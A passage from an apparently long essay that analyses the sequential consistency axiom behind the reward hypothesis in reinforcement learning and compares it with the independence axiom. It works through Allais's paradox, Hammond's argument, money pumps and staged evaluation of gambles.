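The axiom is too strong if q is 0. C then never produces h, so the replacement changes nothing, and C[h→A] and C[h→B] are both C. No agent prefers C to itself, so the axiom would forbid the agent to prefer h·A to h·B. Anyone who would rather have 3,000 than nothing after h would violate it, including expected utility maximisers. Bowling and colleagues can't intend this, since they say that independence implies the axiom. The axiom needs the extra condition that C gives h a positive probability.

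With that condition, sequential consistency is a special case of independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on goals with strictly ranked priorities, describes independence as a cancellation law because it lets us cancel whatever two gambles have in common. Sequential consistency lets us cancel D only if the agent will at some point reach the h branch, where D can no longer happen, and A and B follow the same past.

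Allais's tickets show how much this leaves out. Suppose someone first learns whether their ticket is among numbers 1 to 34 or 35 to 100, and then learns the exact number. Let h be the news that it is among the first 34. Given h, the safe option pays $2,400, and the risky one has a 33/34 chance of paying $2,500. The two versions of Allais's choice differ only in the prize for tickets 35 to 100, which belongs to D, so sequential consistency requires choosing the safe option in both versions or the risky option in both. But if a single draw reveals the ticket and the prize together, there is no shared h at which the gambles diverge, and the axiom does not apply. People who give the usual mixed answer to the single-draw questions therefore violate independence but not sequential consistency.

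### Keeping to plans or ignoring past risks

The axiom is a condition on a single ranking of gambles over complete histories. By itself, it doesn't constrain what the agent does on reaching h. To predict behaviour from it, we have to assume some link between the ranking and later choices, and the meaning of the axiom depends on that link.

Perhaps an agent that reaches h compares h·A with h·B, as though h had been certain all along. If so, one half of the axiom describes the later choice and the other half describes the plan, so the axiom requires dynamic consistency. Bowling and colleagues seem to mean this when they suggest thinking of the passing of time as the past becoming certain.

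The agent might instead still consult its original ranking of whole plans, and choose A after h if it prefers C[h→A] to C[h→B]. This agent always does what it planned, so it is dynamically consistent whether or not it satisfies the axiom. For this agent, the axiom requires consequentialism, meaning that it must choose as it would if h had been certain, whatever else C might have produced. This matches another of Bowling and colleagues' explanations, that behaviour after some history should not depend on pasts that did not happen.

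A player who values gambles by Tversky and Kahneman's weights prefers the sure 3,000 if survival is certain, but before the earlier risk is resolved prefers the plan to gamble. These preferences violate the axiom whatever the player then does. A naive player plans to gamble but later takes the 3,000, which is dynamically inconsistent. A resolute player keeps to the plan but would take the 3,000 if they had never faced the earlier risk, which violates consequentialism. A sophisticated player foresees taking the 3,000 and plans for it, so their behaviour looks consistent even though they rank the plan to gamble higher.

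This complicates the claim that sequential consistency is hard to reject, because the claim could rest on either of two principles, which have different defenders. One is that people ought to do what they planned, and the other is that they ought to ignore risks that are over. Economists generally state the two separately, as Sarin and Wakker do in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (1998). Webb, who studies risky rewards at different dates, also separates them, starting with a condition about forgone risks and then strengthening it to require that people behave as they planned.

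Sarin and Wakker use the name "sequential consistency" for a different condition. It applies to someone who has settled on a family of formulas for valuing gambles and works backwards through a decision tree, using a formula from that family at each stage. The condition requires that the resulting values of complete strategies also come from a formula in the family.

The axiom, as Bowling and colleagues define it, also excludes some goals that interest engineers, such as those in constrained decision processes. Bowling and colleagues describe another example, in which an agent wants a high total reward but dislikes variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is the average total minus four times the variance of the total. The best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which makes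 the total always 1 and gives a score of 1. Always choosing 1 would score 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. But if the first reward were certain to be 1, choosing 1 again would score 2 and choosing 0 would score 1. So after a first reward of 1, the better choice depends on whether the agent might have received 0.

Bowling and colleagues attribute this case to a violation of their fifth axiom and suggest fixing it by adding the relevant past to the agent's state. An agent that remembers its first reward can carry out the plan, and a suitable reward function would make that plan the best in this problem. But the agent's ranking violates sequential consistency, and therefore independence, so no reward function can represent the whole ranking, however much the agent remembers.

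### The $100 and $110 comparison

Now let h be 100 uneventful days, X be $100 at once, and Y be $110 a day later. At the start, the person prefers h·Y to h·X. The 100 days are certain to pass, so q is 1, C[h→X] is h·X, and C[h→Y] is h·Y. Any ranking therefore satisfies the axiom here.

A person who keeps one ranking of whole histories also cannot reverse their preference. On day 100 they have lived through h, and the options are still h·X and h·Y. They preferred h·Y at the start, so they still prefer it and wait for the $110.

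This is true even of a hyperbolic discounter, if they always discount from the same date. Someone impatient enough to prefer an immediate $100 still values the $110 more when discounting from day 0. If they still discount from day 0 when day 100 arrives, they get the same two values and wait. If they also rank gambles by the average of these values, they satisfy independence, and so sequential consistency. But they violate memorylessness. Without the 100 days in front, they prefer X to Y, so adding the same past to both reverses the preference. In Halevy's terms, this person is time consistent, but their preferences are neither stationary nor time invariant.

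The reversal happens only if the ranking changes with the date. The person's tastes might change, or they might restart the same ranking each day, as if their life began that day. On day 100, someone who restarts compares X with Y instead of h·X with h·Y, and takes the $100.

An example from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how costly restarting can be. Each day, an agent either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, but loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Adding everything up from the first day gives these totals:

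| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays on the first day and plans to work from then on. If on the second day it still ranks whole histories from the first day, playing once (3.20) beats playing twice (3.18), so it works. If it instead restarts the ranking on the second day, the same table applies to the days that remain, so it plays again and puts off work until the next day. It does this every day and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

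Pitis solves this by letting the past affect the weights. After the first day, the agent multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. Working from now on is then worth 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent carries out its plan. However, its reward is no longer Markov in terms of the two original objectives. More generally, Pitis proves that unless the weights can depend on the past, objectives with different discount factors cannot be combined in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that also leaves the agent indifferent between options that are equally good by every objective.

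Pitis's dynamic consistency axiom requires an agent to rank two policies the same way before and after a first step that they share. Its form is closer to memorylessness than to sequential consistency, and it excludes daily procrastination, which sequential consistency does not. Bowling and colleagues say only that sequential consistency is "related to" dynamic inconsistency in behavioural economics. That is fair, but their example concerns time, whereas sequential consistency concerns chance. The 3,000 and 4,000 game would have illustrated sequential consistency better.

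### What it takes to get independence back

Sequential consistency is weaker than independence, but together with a few further assumptions it implies independence. Take any gambles A, B and C, and a coin that lands heads with probability p. Let h be the history in which the agent sees heads, and k the one in which it sees tails.

1. The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers h·A to h·B, by memorylessness.
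2. It prefers h·A to h·B exactly when it prefers p(h·A) + (1 − p)(k·C) to p(h·B) + (1 − p)(k·C), by sequential consistency.
3. It is indifferent between p(h·A) + (1 − p)(k·C) and pA + (1 − p)C, and likewise with B in place of A, because it doesn't care about a preliminary coin flip.
4. So it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, which is independence.

If A is an apple, B a banana and C chocolate, the third line means that the agent doesn't care whether it watches a coin decide between fruit and chocolate or simply receives one of them with the same probabilities. The flip has to be free and instant, since an impatient agent would mind waiting. A slightly weaker assumption also works, namely that adding the same flip to both gambles never changes which one the agent prefers.

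The assumption about the coin is stronger than it looks. Suppose the agent prefers h·A to h·B. Lines 2 and 3 hold for every C, so with a fair coin and C equal to A, the agent prefers A to an even mixture of A and B. With C equal to B, it prefers the even mixture to B. By transitivity, it prefers A to B. The same steps work for indifference and for the opposite preference, so lines 2 and 3 already imply that seeing heads doesn't affect how the agent ranks continuations, which is all the memorylessness that line 1 needs. Anyone with complete and transitive preferences who accepts sequential consistency and rejects independence must therefore care about the flip, and it isn't enough for them to let the past affect their tastes.

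A player can care about the flip by valuing a gamble backwards, replacing each later stage with the sure amount they judge equally good. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the player replaces the 80% chance of 4,000 with a sure 2,440. A 25% chance of that 2,440 is worth about 710, while a single draw with a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 1,040. The plan to take the 3,000 is still worth 870, which is more than the gamble valued in stages, so the player's plan and later choice agree. Segal's (1990) *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* studies preferences of this kind and reports evidence that people often violate reduction but seem to accept the replacement of a later stage by its sure equivalent.

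Economists knew the result behind the four lines long before the reward hypothesis. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, proved that, for anyone who satisfies consequentialism and reduction, dynamic consistency is equivalent to independence. Volij (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries*, showed that, given dynamic consistency and either of the other two conditions, the remaining one is equivalent to independence.

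In the four lines, indifference to the coin flip replaces reduction. Memorylessness and sequential consistency together replace consequentialism and dynamic consistency, and what each contributes depends on how the agent makes later choices. Karni and Schmeidler's theorem applies to an agent that treats h as certain once it happens. Such an agent is already a consequentialist, so it remains to show that it keeps to its plans. Volij's theorem applies to an agent that always consults its original ranking of plans, and so already keeps to them, but consequentialism still has to be added. Given reduction and the condition each was missing, both agents satisfy independence.

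Bowling and colleagues state sequential consistency as a condition on a single ranking, while the economists state their conditions for choices at different points in a tree. The single ranking makes the axiom more compact but hides which of the two principles is in question. Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, later derived independence from still weaker assumptions that do not involve numerical probabilities.

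### The axioms in recent work on goals

Most researchers who have discussed Bowling and colleagues' theorem focus on its five axioms and treat them as commitments a designer may decline. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) warn that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five, whether or not they suit the goal. Completeness, for example, requires that any two experiences be comparable, even for someone who thinks happiness and justice have no common measure. Independence excludes risk-sensitive goals, and they cite Allais's paradox as the reason for concern. They recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals.

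Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, develop this into a comparison with logic. Like a symbol in logic, a reward of 7 has no meaning until someone supplies rules for interpreting it, and different rules give different languages for goals. Some logicians reject the law of excluded middle, and a designer might similarly reject an axiom about preferences. In Abel and Ho's list of goal languages, risk-sensitive and constrained objectives can express more than Markov rewards can. Abel also co-wrote the paper that introduced sequential consistency, but he and Ho leave open which axioms, if any, a goal has to satisfy.

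Other papers relax memorylessness, for example by adding a running total to what the agent observes. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this total a stock and states its own version of independence for gambles that come with a stock. Such an agent can pursue goals that depend on how much it has accumulated but not on the rest of its history, such as keeping its total within a certain range.

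Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, goes further and lets the entire actual past affect attitudes to time and risk, so someone may view the same future differently after a trauma than after a triumph. The paper keeps a form of dynamic consistency. If two plans involve the same consumption today, and one is at least as good as the other after every possible next event, it must be at least as good now. Each later comparison depends on the actual history and the rest of the plan, but not on events that could have happened but didn't. The agent can treat two histories as the same if they end in the same physical state, if it is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and if they remain equivalent after any further step they share. Grouping histories this way gives the smallest memory that can support the agent's preferences.

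*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) applies independence only to randomness that the environment supplies. Many reinforcement learning programs choose actions partly at random, favouring better ones, and count the freedom to choose as valuable in itself. With two actions worth 10 each, a standard formula puts the value of having the choice at 10 + ln 2 (about 10.69), but the value is 10 if a coin flip determines the action. If the agent's own random choice counts as a lottery, the extra 0.69 violates independence. Pitis argues that it shouldn't count as one, because the agent can still change its mind when it makes the choice itself, but not when it is bound by a coin flip.

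This distinction is hard to express in Bowling and colleagues' framework. They calculate the probability of a history by multiplying the environment's probabilities by the agent's own, and the resulting gamble does not show which probabilities came from the environment and which from the agent. Sequential consistency therefore applies equally to both kinds of randomness.

In the 2023 paper, Pitis also objects to starting from preferences over histories. When people judge how well things went, they often think about how else things might have gone, and Pitis finds it unclear why such judgements should satisfy independence. The objection applies equally to sequential consistency. If surviving a 75% risk feels different from never having faced one, then h followed by 3,000 is a different outcome in the two cases, even though a history that lists only observations and actions may be identical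 in both.

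## Keeping both axioms: the case for expected utility

An expected utility maximiser satisfies both independence and sequential consistency, but cannot give the popular pair of answers in the 3,000 and 4,000 game. Anyone who prefers the gamble beforehand but the sure 3,000 at the choice point would have to change one answer, and defenders of expected utility think that person should want to.

Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, did change his mind. Hammond (2022) recounts in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* that Savage realised his own answers to Allais's questions violated independence and decided he had made an error. He compared it to the error of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that if he already had the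 car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. The player would make a similar error by treating the difference between 25% and 20% as trifling because the chance of winning nothing is large either way. Those five percentage points matter only if the player survives the first stage, and by then they are the difference between certainty and an 80% chance.

Independence looks obvious in Bowling and colleagues' example of two coins, with fruit on heads and chocolate on tails, because improving one possible result of a gamble seems to improve the gamble. People who give Allais's answers can agree about the coins. They disagree only when the improved result is itself a gamble, because its risks may combine with the other risks. Defenders of independence therefore need an argument that covers this case, and most look for one in choices made over time.

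### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond set out the best-known argument in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988). *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992) presents a shorter version, which starts from decision trees with a consequence at the end of every branch. A consequence includes everything about the path that ought to affect the decision, so it can include much more than a sum of money. A behaviour rule then specifies the acceptable options, always at least one, at each choice point of each tree.

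Hammond makes three assumptions about the rule:

- It covers every possible finite tree, including purely hypothetical ones.
- At any choice point, it names the same options as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. Hammond calls this consistency in subtrees.
- If two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same distributions in both.

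Earlier sections used "consequentialism" to mean ignoring risks that did not materialise, which is called consistency in subtrees here. Hammond uses the word for the last assumption, which we can call indifference to tree structure.

Independence follows from comparing the tree for the two-stage game with the tree for a single choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000.

1. Suppose that the rule picks the sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 when that is the whole problem.
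2. By consistency in subtrees, it also picks the 3,000 after the player survives the first stage. Seen from the start, this behaviour gives a 25% chance of 3,000.
3. The two-stage game and the single choice make the same two distributions available.
4. By indifference to tree structure, the rule must therefore pick the 25% chance of 3,000 in the single choice.

The same steps work for any gambles and probabilities, so the rule satisfies independence.

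Hammond's assumptions also rule out cyclic choices. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and that A is acceptable when all three are offered together. Suppose they can instead take B or go on to a choice between A and C. They would pick C over A at the second step, so they never end up with A, even though the same three options are available. The same problem arises, with the options rearranged, if B or C is the acceptable one.

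Hammond gets from independence to expected utility by also requiring that small changes in probability not suddenly make an acceptable option unacceptable. Without this requirement, a decision rule could maximise the chance of the best outcome and use the chance of the second-best only to break ties. Hammond also removes branches with zero probability, which supplies the condition missing from Bowling and colleagues' version of sequential consistency.

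The theorem gives a weaker form of completeness than it may seem to. In a discussion under a summary by Grilo (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni points out that the theorem in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* concerns how we can represent someone's behaviour. A person who finds two options incomparable and picks arbitrarily behaves like one who finds them equally good.

### Which assumption does the work

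Hammond regards consistency in subtrees as "almost tautological", because someone who reaches a choice point faces only what remains of the tree. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, explains that the theory describes actual behaviour at each point without mentioning earlier plans. Plans and behaviour therefore cannot conflict within the theory.

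But dropping plans from the theory only shifts the disagreement to Hammond's two main assumptions, each of which excludes players whom the other allows. Naive and sophisticated players take the 3,000 after surviving, just as they would if that were the whole problem, so they satisfy consistency in subtrees. They violate indifference to tree structure, however, because they would take the 20% chance of 4,000 in the single choice. A resolute player gets the 20% chance of 4,000 from both trees, which satisfies indifference to tree structure here. But this player gambles after surviving and would take the 3,000 if there had been no earlier risk, which violates consistency in subtrees.

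Hammond's word "consequentialism" suggests only that consequences are what matter. A sophisticated player can agree with that and still end up with different consequences in the two trees. In the two-stage game, this player knows they would take the 3,000, so they cannot expect to get the 20% chance of 4,000. Hammond still counts that chance as available because some plan leads to it. Indifference to tree structure thus requires people to be able to carry out their best plan and to care only about final probabilities. In the terms of earlier sections, it combines dynamic consistency with reduction.

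The resolute player objects to the "almost tautological" part instead. If an escaped risk can affect which option is best now, the same remaining options can pose different problems in different trees. This is Machina's reply. Gul and Lantto keep the assumption that behaviour in every tree maximises a single ranking of final probabilities, but require less agreement between trees. A gamble that was among the best at the start must still be an acceptable choice later if it is still on offer and no new options have been added. This leads only to a property weaker than independence, called betweenness. Under betweenness, someone indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Many people who violate independence can satisfy betweenness.

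Hammond replies to such objections by widening what counts as a consequence. If a past risk or a resolution matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome. But then the two trees may no longer offer the same consequences, and step 4 fails. Hammond accepts that this can make the assumption a tautology, and would rather argue about which consequences are relevant.

That argument is hard to avoid. The lecture notes *Risk* describe someone who answers Allais's questions near the end of their life. The draw will take place after they die, and the money will go to their children, who will know nothing about the draw. Nobody will feel regret, but the person may still want to avoid a risky option when a safe one is available. We can make the person's answers consistent with expected utility by writing "took a risk instead of a safe option" into the outcome. But if we put no limit on such descriptions,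 we could do the same for any behaviour, and independence would exclude nothing.

### A player who pays twice

A different kind of argument appeals to the losses that can result from violating independence. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) criticises Hammond's argument and replaces it with one about sure losses. Such arguments often take the form of a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free.

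Suppose a naive player owns a ticket for the two-stage game that pays 3,000 if the player survives the first stage. Before that stage, a dealer offers to exchange it, for a fee of 10, for a ticket that gives an 80% chance of 4,000 on survival. By the decision weights used earlier, the player's ticket is worth 870 and the dealer's 1,040, so the player pays. If the player survives, the dealer offers to swap the tickets back for another 10. The sure 3,000 is now worth 3,000 and the gamble 2,440, so the player pays again.

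| | Game ends at once (75%) | Player survives (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both exchanges | 0 | 3,000 |
| Pay for both exchanges | −10 | 2,980 |

The player is worse off whatever happens. The fees could also be much larger, since at face value the first exchange is worth up to 170 to this player and the second up to 560.

Nobody can money-pump an expected utility maximiser. The forum post *Money pumping* gives a short proof. Suppose someone trades a gamble between A and B for a gamble between C and D with the same probabilities, because they prefer it. If they satisfy independence, they must prefer C to A or D to B. After the draw, in at least one case, they hold something they prefer to what they gave up. No series of such trades can take them back to where they started in every case.

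A sophisticated player also escapes this dealer. They foresee that they would change the ticket back after surviving, so they refuse the first exchange rather than pay for a gamble they would never take. A resolute player pays the first 10, keeps the gamble and refuses the second exchange. To lose money, a player must have the popular preferences and also ignore their own later choice.

### A pump for players with foresight

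Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, describes a money pump that also works against the sophisticated player. This time the player starts with the ticket that gives an 80% chance of 4,000 if they survive. If they do survive, the dealer will let them exchange it for a sure 3,000 for free. Before the game, the dealer offers to cancel that later exchange for a fee of 10.

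A sophisticated player reasons backwards. If they refuse to pay, they will take the 3,000 after surviving, so refusing is worth 870. Paying guarantees that they keep the gamble, which is worth about 1,030 after the fee, so they pay.

| | Game ends at once | Survives and wins | Survives and loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Pay to cancel the exchange | −10 | 3,990 | −10 |

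The player could have had the same gamble for free by refusing both offers. They might reply that this was never a real possibility, because they would have accepted the exchange. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson agrees that the payment may be sensible for someone with these preferences, but criticizes the preferences themselves, since they are the only reason the player can't get the gamble for free. This reply has some force, because Ulysses can blame the Sirens' song for changing what he wants, whereas this player has the same preferences throughout and still has to pay for protection from them.

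One problem with reasoning backwards is that it may require someone to predict that they will choose rationally at a point they could only have reached by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this by using decision problems that end as soon as someone makes a choice that backward reasoning recommends. The dealer's offer is like this, because paying leaves nothing more to choose. Suppose that refusing to pay were rational. Then the player would still be rational after surviving, and would take the 3,000. But that makes refusing worth 870, against 1,030 for paying, so refusing is irrational. The argument never relies on how the player would behave after a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, make a similar argument against people who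 avoid or seek out bets with unknown odds.

This deals with one objection to backward reasoning, but the pump has two further limits. One is that it works only against an outright reversal, in which someone prefers A to B but prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing A. The independence axiom also forbids indifference between the two mixtures. Gustafsson shows that this gap matters with a deliberately odd theory that has good, neutral and cancelling outcomes. The value of a gamble is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but a gamble that gives an even chance of either one or a cancelling outcome is worth zero. The theory therefore violates independence without a reversal. To exclude it, Gustafsson has to add completeness, transitivity and a principle that improving one possible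 outcome always improves a gamble.

The other limit is that *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that if some possible situation forces people with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational everywhere. Someone who will never face such a situation may not be persuaded.

### Allais's answers and a coin toss

Allais's questions need a different set-up, because people who give the usual answers have not said how they rank the gambles on tickets 1 to 34 alone. Gustafsson generalises an argument from the 1960s by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Suppose a fair coin determines which of Allais's two choices someone faces. On heads they have the risky option from the first choice and would pay $1 to swap it for the safe $2,400. On tails they have the safe option from the second choice and would pay $1 to swap it for the risky one.

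Before the toss, paying whichever side comes up gives a 16.5% chance of $2,500, a 50% chance of $2,400 and a 33.5% chance of nothing, minus the dollar paid. Never paying gives the same chances of the same prizes without the loss of a dollar. Since the risks are identical, a very cautious person should prefer to keep the dollar.

A person with foresight would pay 50 cents before the toss to prevent the later exchanges, losing 50 cents however the coin and the ticket turn out. By contrast, if someone who satisfies sequential consistency but rejects independence gives Allais's answers after the toss, then before the toss they must also rank the plan to pay above the plan not to pay. They never change their mind, but they prefer to give up a dollar for the same final chances because they care how chance is resolved in stages.

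### Paying not to learn

Violating independence can also make free information unwelcome. Suppose the host of the two-stage game announces whether the player has survived, and can do so before or after the player chooses between 3,000 and the gamble. A sophisticated player who hears the announcement first will take the 3,000, so that arrangement is worth 870 to them beforehand. If they must choose first, they will gamble, and the arrangement is worth 1,040. They would therefore pay the host up to 170 to delay the announcement until they have chosen.

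An expected utility maximiser would never do this. Let P(s) be the probability of news s, and U(a | s) the expected utility of action a given that news. Choosing after the news is worth

Σ P(s) × max U(a | s),

where the maximum is over actions and can differ from one piece of news to another. Choosing beforehand is worth

max Σ P(s) × U(a | s),

where one action has to serve for all the news. The first value can't be lower, because someone who hears the news is free to choose the action they would have chosen without it. In the host's game the two are equal, because the choice matters only if the player survives. The announcement is useless to the maximiser, but harmless.

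The sophisticated player pays to avoid the announcement only because of what they would do after hearing it. The announcement isn't unpleasant and doesn't affect the prizes, so they lack the kind of good reason people sometimes have for not learning something, such as wanting to enjoy a film without knowing the ending. They can defend the payment as the price of a commitment, the same defence they gave to the dealer. Naive and resolute players wouldn't pay. After the announcement, the naive player takes the 3,000 despite having expected to gamble, while the resolute player gambles.

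### Resolute players and the choice of what to give up

The resolute player also beats the dealer who charges for cancelling the exchange. They refuse to pay, survive, refuse the exchange and keep the gamble for free. The prediction that they would take the 3,000 relies on what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on the parts of the tree that the person can still reach. The resolute player rejects this principle, which is consequentialism in the earlier sense, not Hammond's.

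Gustafsson therefore argues against resolute choice separately in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considering its possible explanations one at a time. If the player still prefers the 3,000 but gambles anyway, the earlier objection to choosing against an all-things-considered preference applies. If making a plan changes their preferences, they avoid the problem by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticize. If the plan makes them unable to take the 3,000, they have a way to bind themselves that the original game did not include, and a dealer could charge for it.

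These objections are fairly strong, but the player may really prefer the gamble after surviving, because they care about keeping to the plan or about the risk they faced. Gustafsson replies that the reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed by then, so caring about it for its own sake is irrational, much like caring about a sunk cost. He admits that this reply goes beyond the purely formal approach to decision theory, which places no limits on what people may care about. Backward reasoning can't support the reply, because it already assumes that the player will ignore the past risk.

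A player who values gambles in stages keeps sequential consistency but gives up reduction, and also escapes both dealers. Even before the game, they prefer the plan to take the 3,000, so they never pay to hold the gamble or to protect it.

A sure loss shows that the popular answers can't be combined with everything else the losing player accepts, but it doesn't show that the answers are the mistake. To conclude that, we also have to accept that escaped risks should not affect later choices and that only final probabilities matter. Sequential consistency can support the claim about escaped risks, but not the claim about final probabilities.

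## Giving up independence and keeping sequential consistency

The player who values gambles in stages plans to take the 3,000, takes it, and pays neither dealer. This player still violates independence, so one can reject that axiom and keep sequential consistency. But the player then has to care how chance is divided into stages.

### Working backwards through a gamble

Staged evaluation begins with the last stage, where the player replaces each gamble with its sure equivalent. Wherever they have a choice, they keep only the best amount. These amounts become the prizes of the stage before, and the player repeats the process until one amount is left. Sarin and Wakker call this folding back and point out that most economists who model choices over time assume it.

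An expected utility maximiser can also value plans in stages, and gets the same ranking as by multiplying out the probabilities. But a player can instead use a rule other than expected utility at each stage. With the decision weights from earlier sections, the plan to gamble is worth 2,440 × 0.29 = 708 in stages, less than the 870 for the plan to take the 3,000. In a single draw with the same final odds, the chance of 4,000 is worth 1,040, more than the 870 for the chance of 3,000.

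To see why this satisfies sequential consistency in general, let v(A) be the sure amount that the player finds as good as continuation A once history h has happened. This amount may depend on h, but not on anything that could have happened instead. Compare C[h→A] with C[h→B]. Working backwards, the player gets the same number in both gambles for every branch that does not pass through h. The gambles differ only at h, where one has v(A) and the other v(B). Their values are therefore F(v(A)) and F(v(B)), where F is the rest of the calculation. In the game above, F(v) is 0.29 × v.

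If improving a later stage always improves the whole, F is strictly increasing. The player then prefers C[h→A] to C[h→B] exactly when v(A) is greater than v(B). The same reasoning applies to h·A and h·B, where h is certain and there are no other branches. The two preferences therefore always match, as the axiom requires.

The axiom requires the improvement to be strict, which rules out valuing each stage by its worst possible result. Someone who does this prefers the 3,000 after surviving, but beforehand values both plans at zero because the game might end at once.

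The proof places almost no limits on how the player values a single draw, so the player can still give the usual Allais answers there. Segal states the general result for two-stage gambles. Reduction, continuity and the principle of replacing a later stage by its sure equivalent together imply expected utility. But either reduction or the replacement principle alone is compatible with any preferences over single-stage gambles. Someone who relies on this result rejects the step about the preliminary coin flip in the earlier derivation of independence.

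### Caring about when news arrives

Economists first studied preferences of this kind as attitudes to the timing of information. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for the preferences of people who care when a gamble's uncertainty is resolved. They applied the idea to series of decisions in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (1979).

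In a simple two-period version, a future with expected utility q has value Φ(q) today, where Φ is an increasing function. If someone will learn the result today, the value is instead the average of Φ over the possible results. Suppose they have a 50% chance of a prize with utility 1, and otherwise get 0.

| | Learn the result today | Learn the result tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(q) = q² | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
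| Φ(q) = √q | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 | √0.5 = 0.71 |

The first person wants to learn the outcome early, and the second wants to learn it late. But within any one period, both still average utilities weighted by probability, so neither can give Allais's answers when a single draw settles everything.

Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, removed that restriction. Their consistency axiom is close to sequential consistency. It requires a person to prefer a coin flip today that leads to continuation A or C over one that leads to B or C exactly when they would prefer A to B tomorrow. Chew and Epstein prove that if the person also doesn't mind whether the coin is flipped today or tomorrow, their preferences tomorrow must follow expected utility theory.

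If the timing does matter to them, other rules become possible. Chew and Epstein describe a PhD student who is about to spend a month in France. The examiners have graded his exams, and he can learn the result before he leaves or when he returns. Chew and Epstein consider either preference perfectly rational. If he instead has a job offer from one of two universities that he likes equally, but doesn't know which, he probably cares less about when he finds out. Someone who is indifferent to timing only in cases like the second, where the possible continuations are equally good, need not maximise expected utility but, given a weak further condition, must still satisfy betweenness.

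Haskell's model, in which the actual past can affect attitudes to time and risk, also works in stages. The value of a plan after history h is

U(h, plan) = W(h, c, M(h, u)),

where c is consumption today and u lists the value of what follows each possible next event. M turns this list into a single sure equivalent, and W combines the result with today's consumption. Under some further conditions, the agent can find the best plan by working backwards with only a summary of each history, such as wealth or habits. Haskell requires only that an improvement later on never makes the whole worse, which allows the worst-case player described above. To guarantee sequential consistency, M and W would have to be strictly increasing.

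### Using the same kind of rule at every stage

Someone who finds a particular rule convincing may want it to hold for whole plans as well as for each stage, which is what Sarin and Wakker's own version of sequential consistency requires. They worked out where different families of rules can depart from expected utility while meeting it:

| Family | How it values a gamble | Stages that may depart from expected utility |
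|---|---|---|
| Multiple priors | By the lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions | All |
| Rank-dependent | With weights that depend on how each result ranks among the others | Last only |
| Betweenness | So that a mixture of two equally good gambles is as good as either | First only |
| Weighted utility | With weights that depend on the result itself | None |

Under rank-dependent rules, a result's weight depends on its rank in the whole gamble. If a prize on one branch improves, it can overtake a prize on another and change the weights there. But in folding back, a branch's value can't depend on prizes elsewhere. Sarin and Wakker show that rank-dependent rules and folding back are compatible only if the earlier stage uses ordinary probabilities.

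In one of their examples, a first event has a probability of one half, and if it happens, one of two further events follows. In the second stage, the event with the better result gets a weight of 0.4 and the other gets 0.6. Once the first event happens, a bet that pays 100 on just one of the further events is worth 40, whichever event it is. Holding both bets guarantees 100, so the two weights of 0.4 can't be probabilities. Before the first event, each bet is worth half as much, or 20.

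The player in the 3,000 and 4,000 game uses decision weights at both stages, which satisfies the axiom of Bowling and colleagues but not Sarin and Wakker's condition. To satisfy both, the player could use the unweighted 25% probability for the first stage and decision weights only for the second. The plan to take the 3,000 would then be worth 750 and the plan to gamble 610, so the plan and the choice would still agree.

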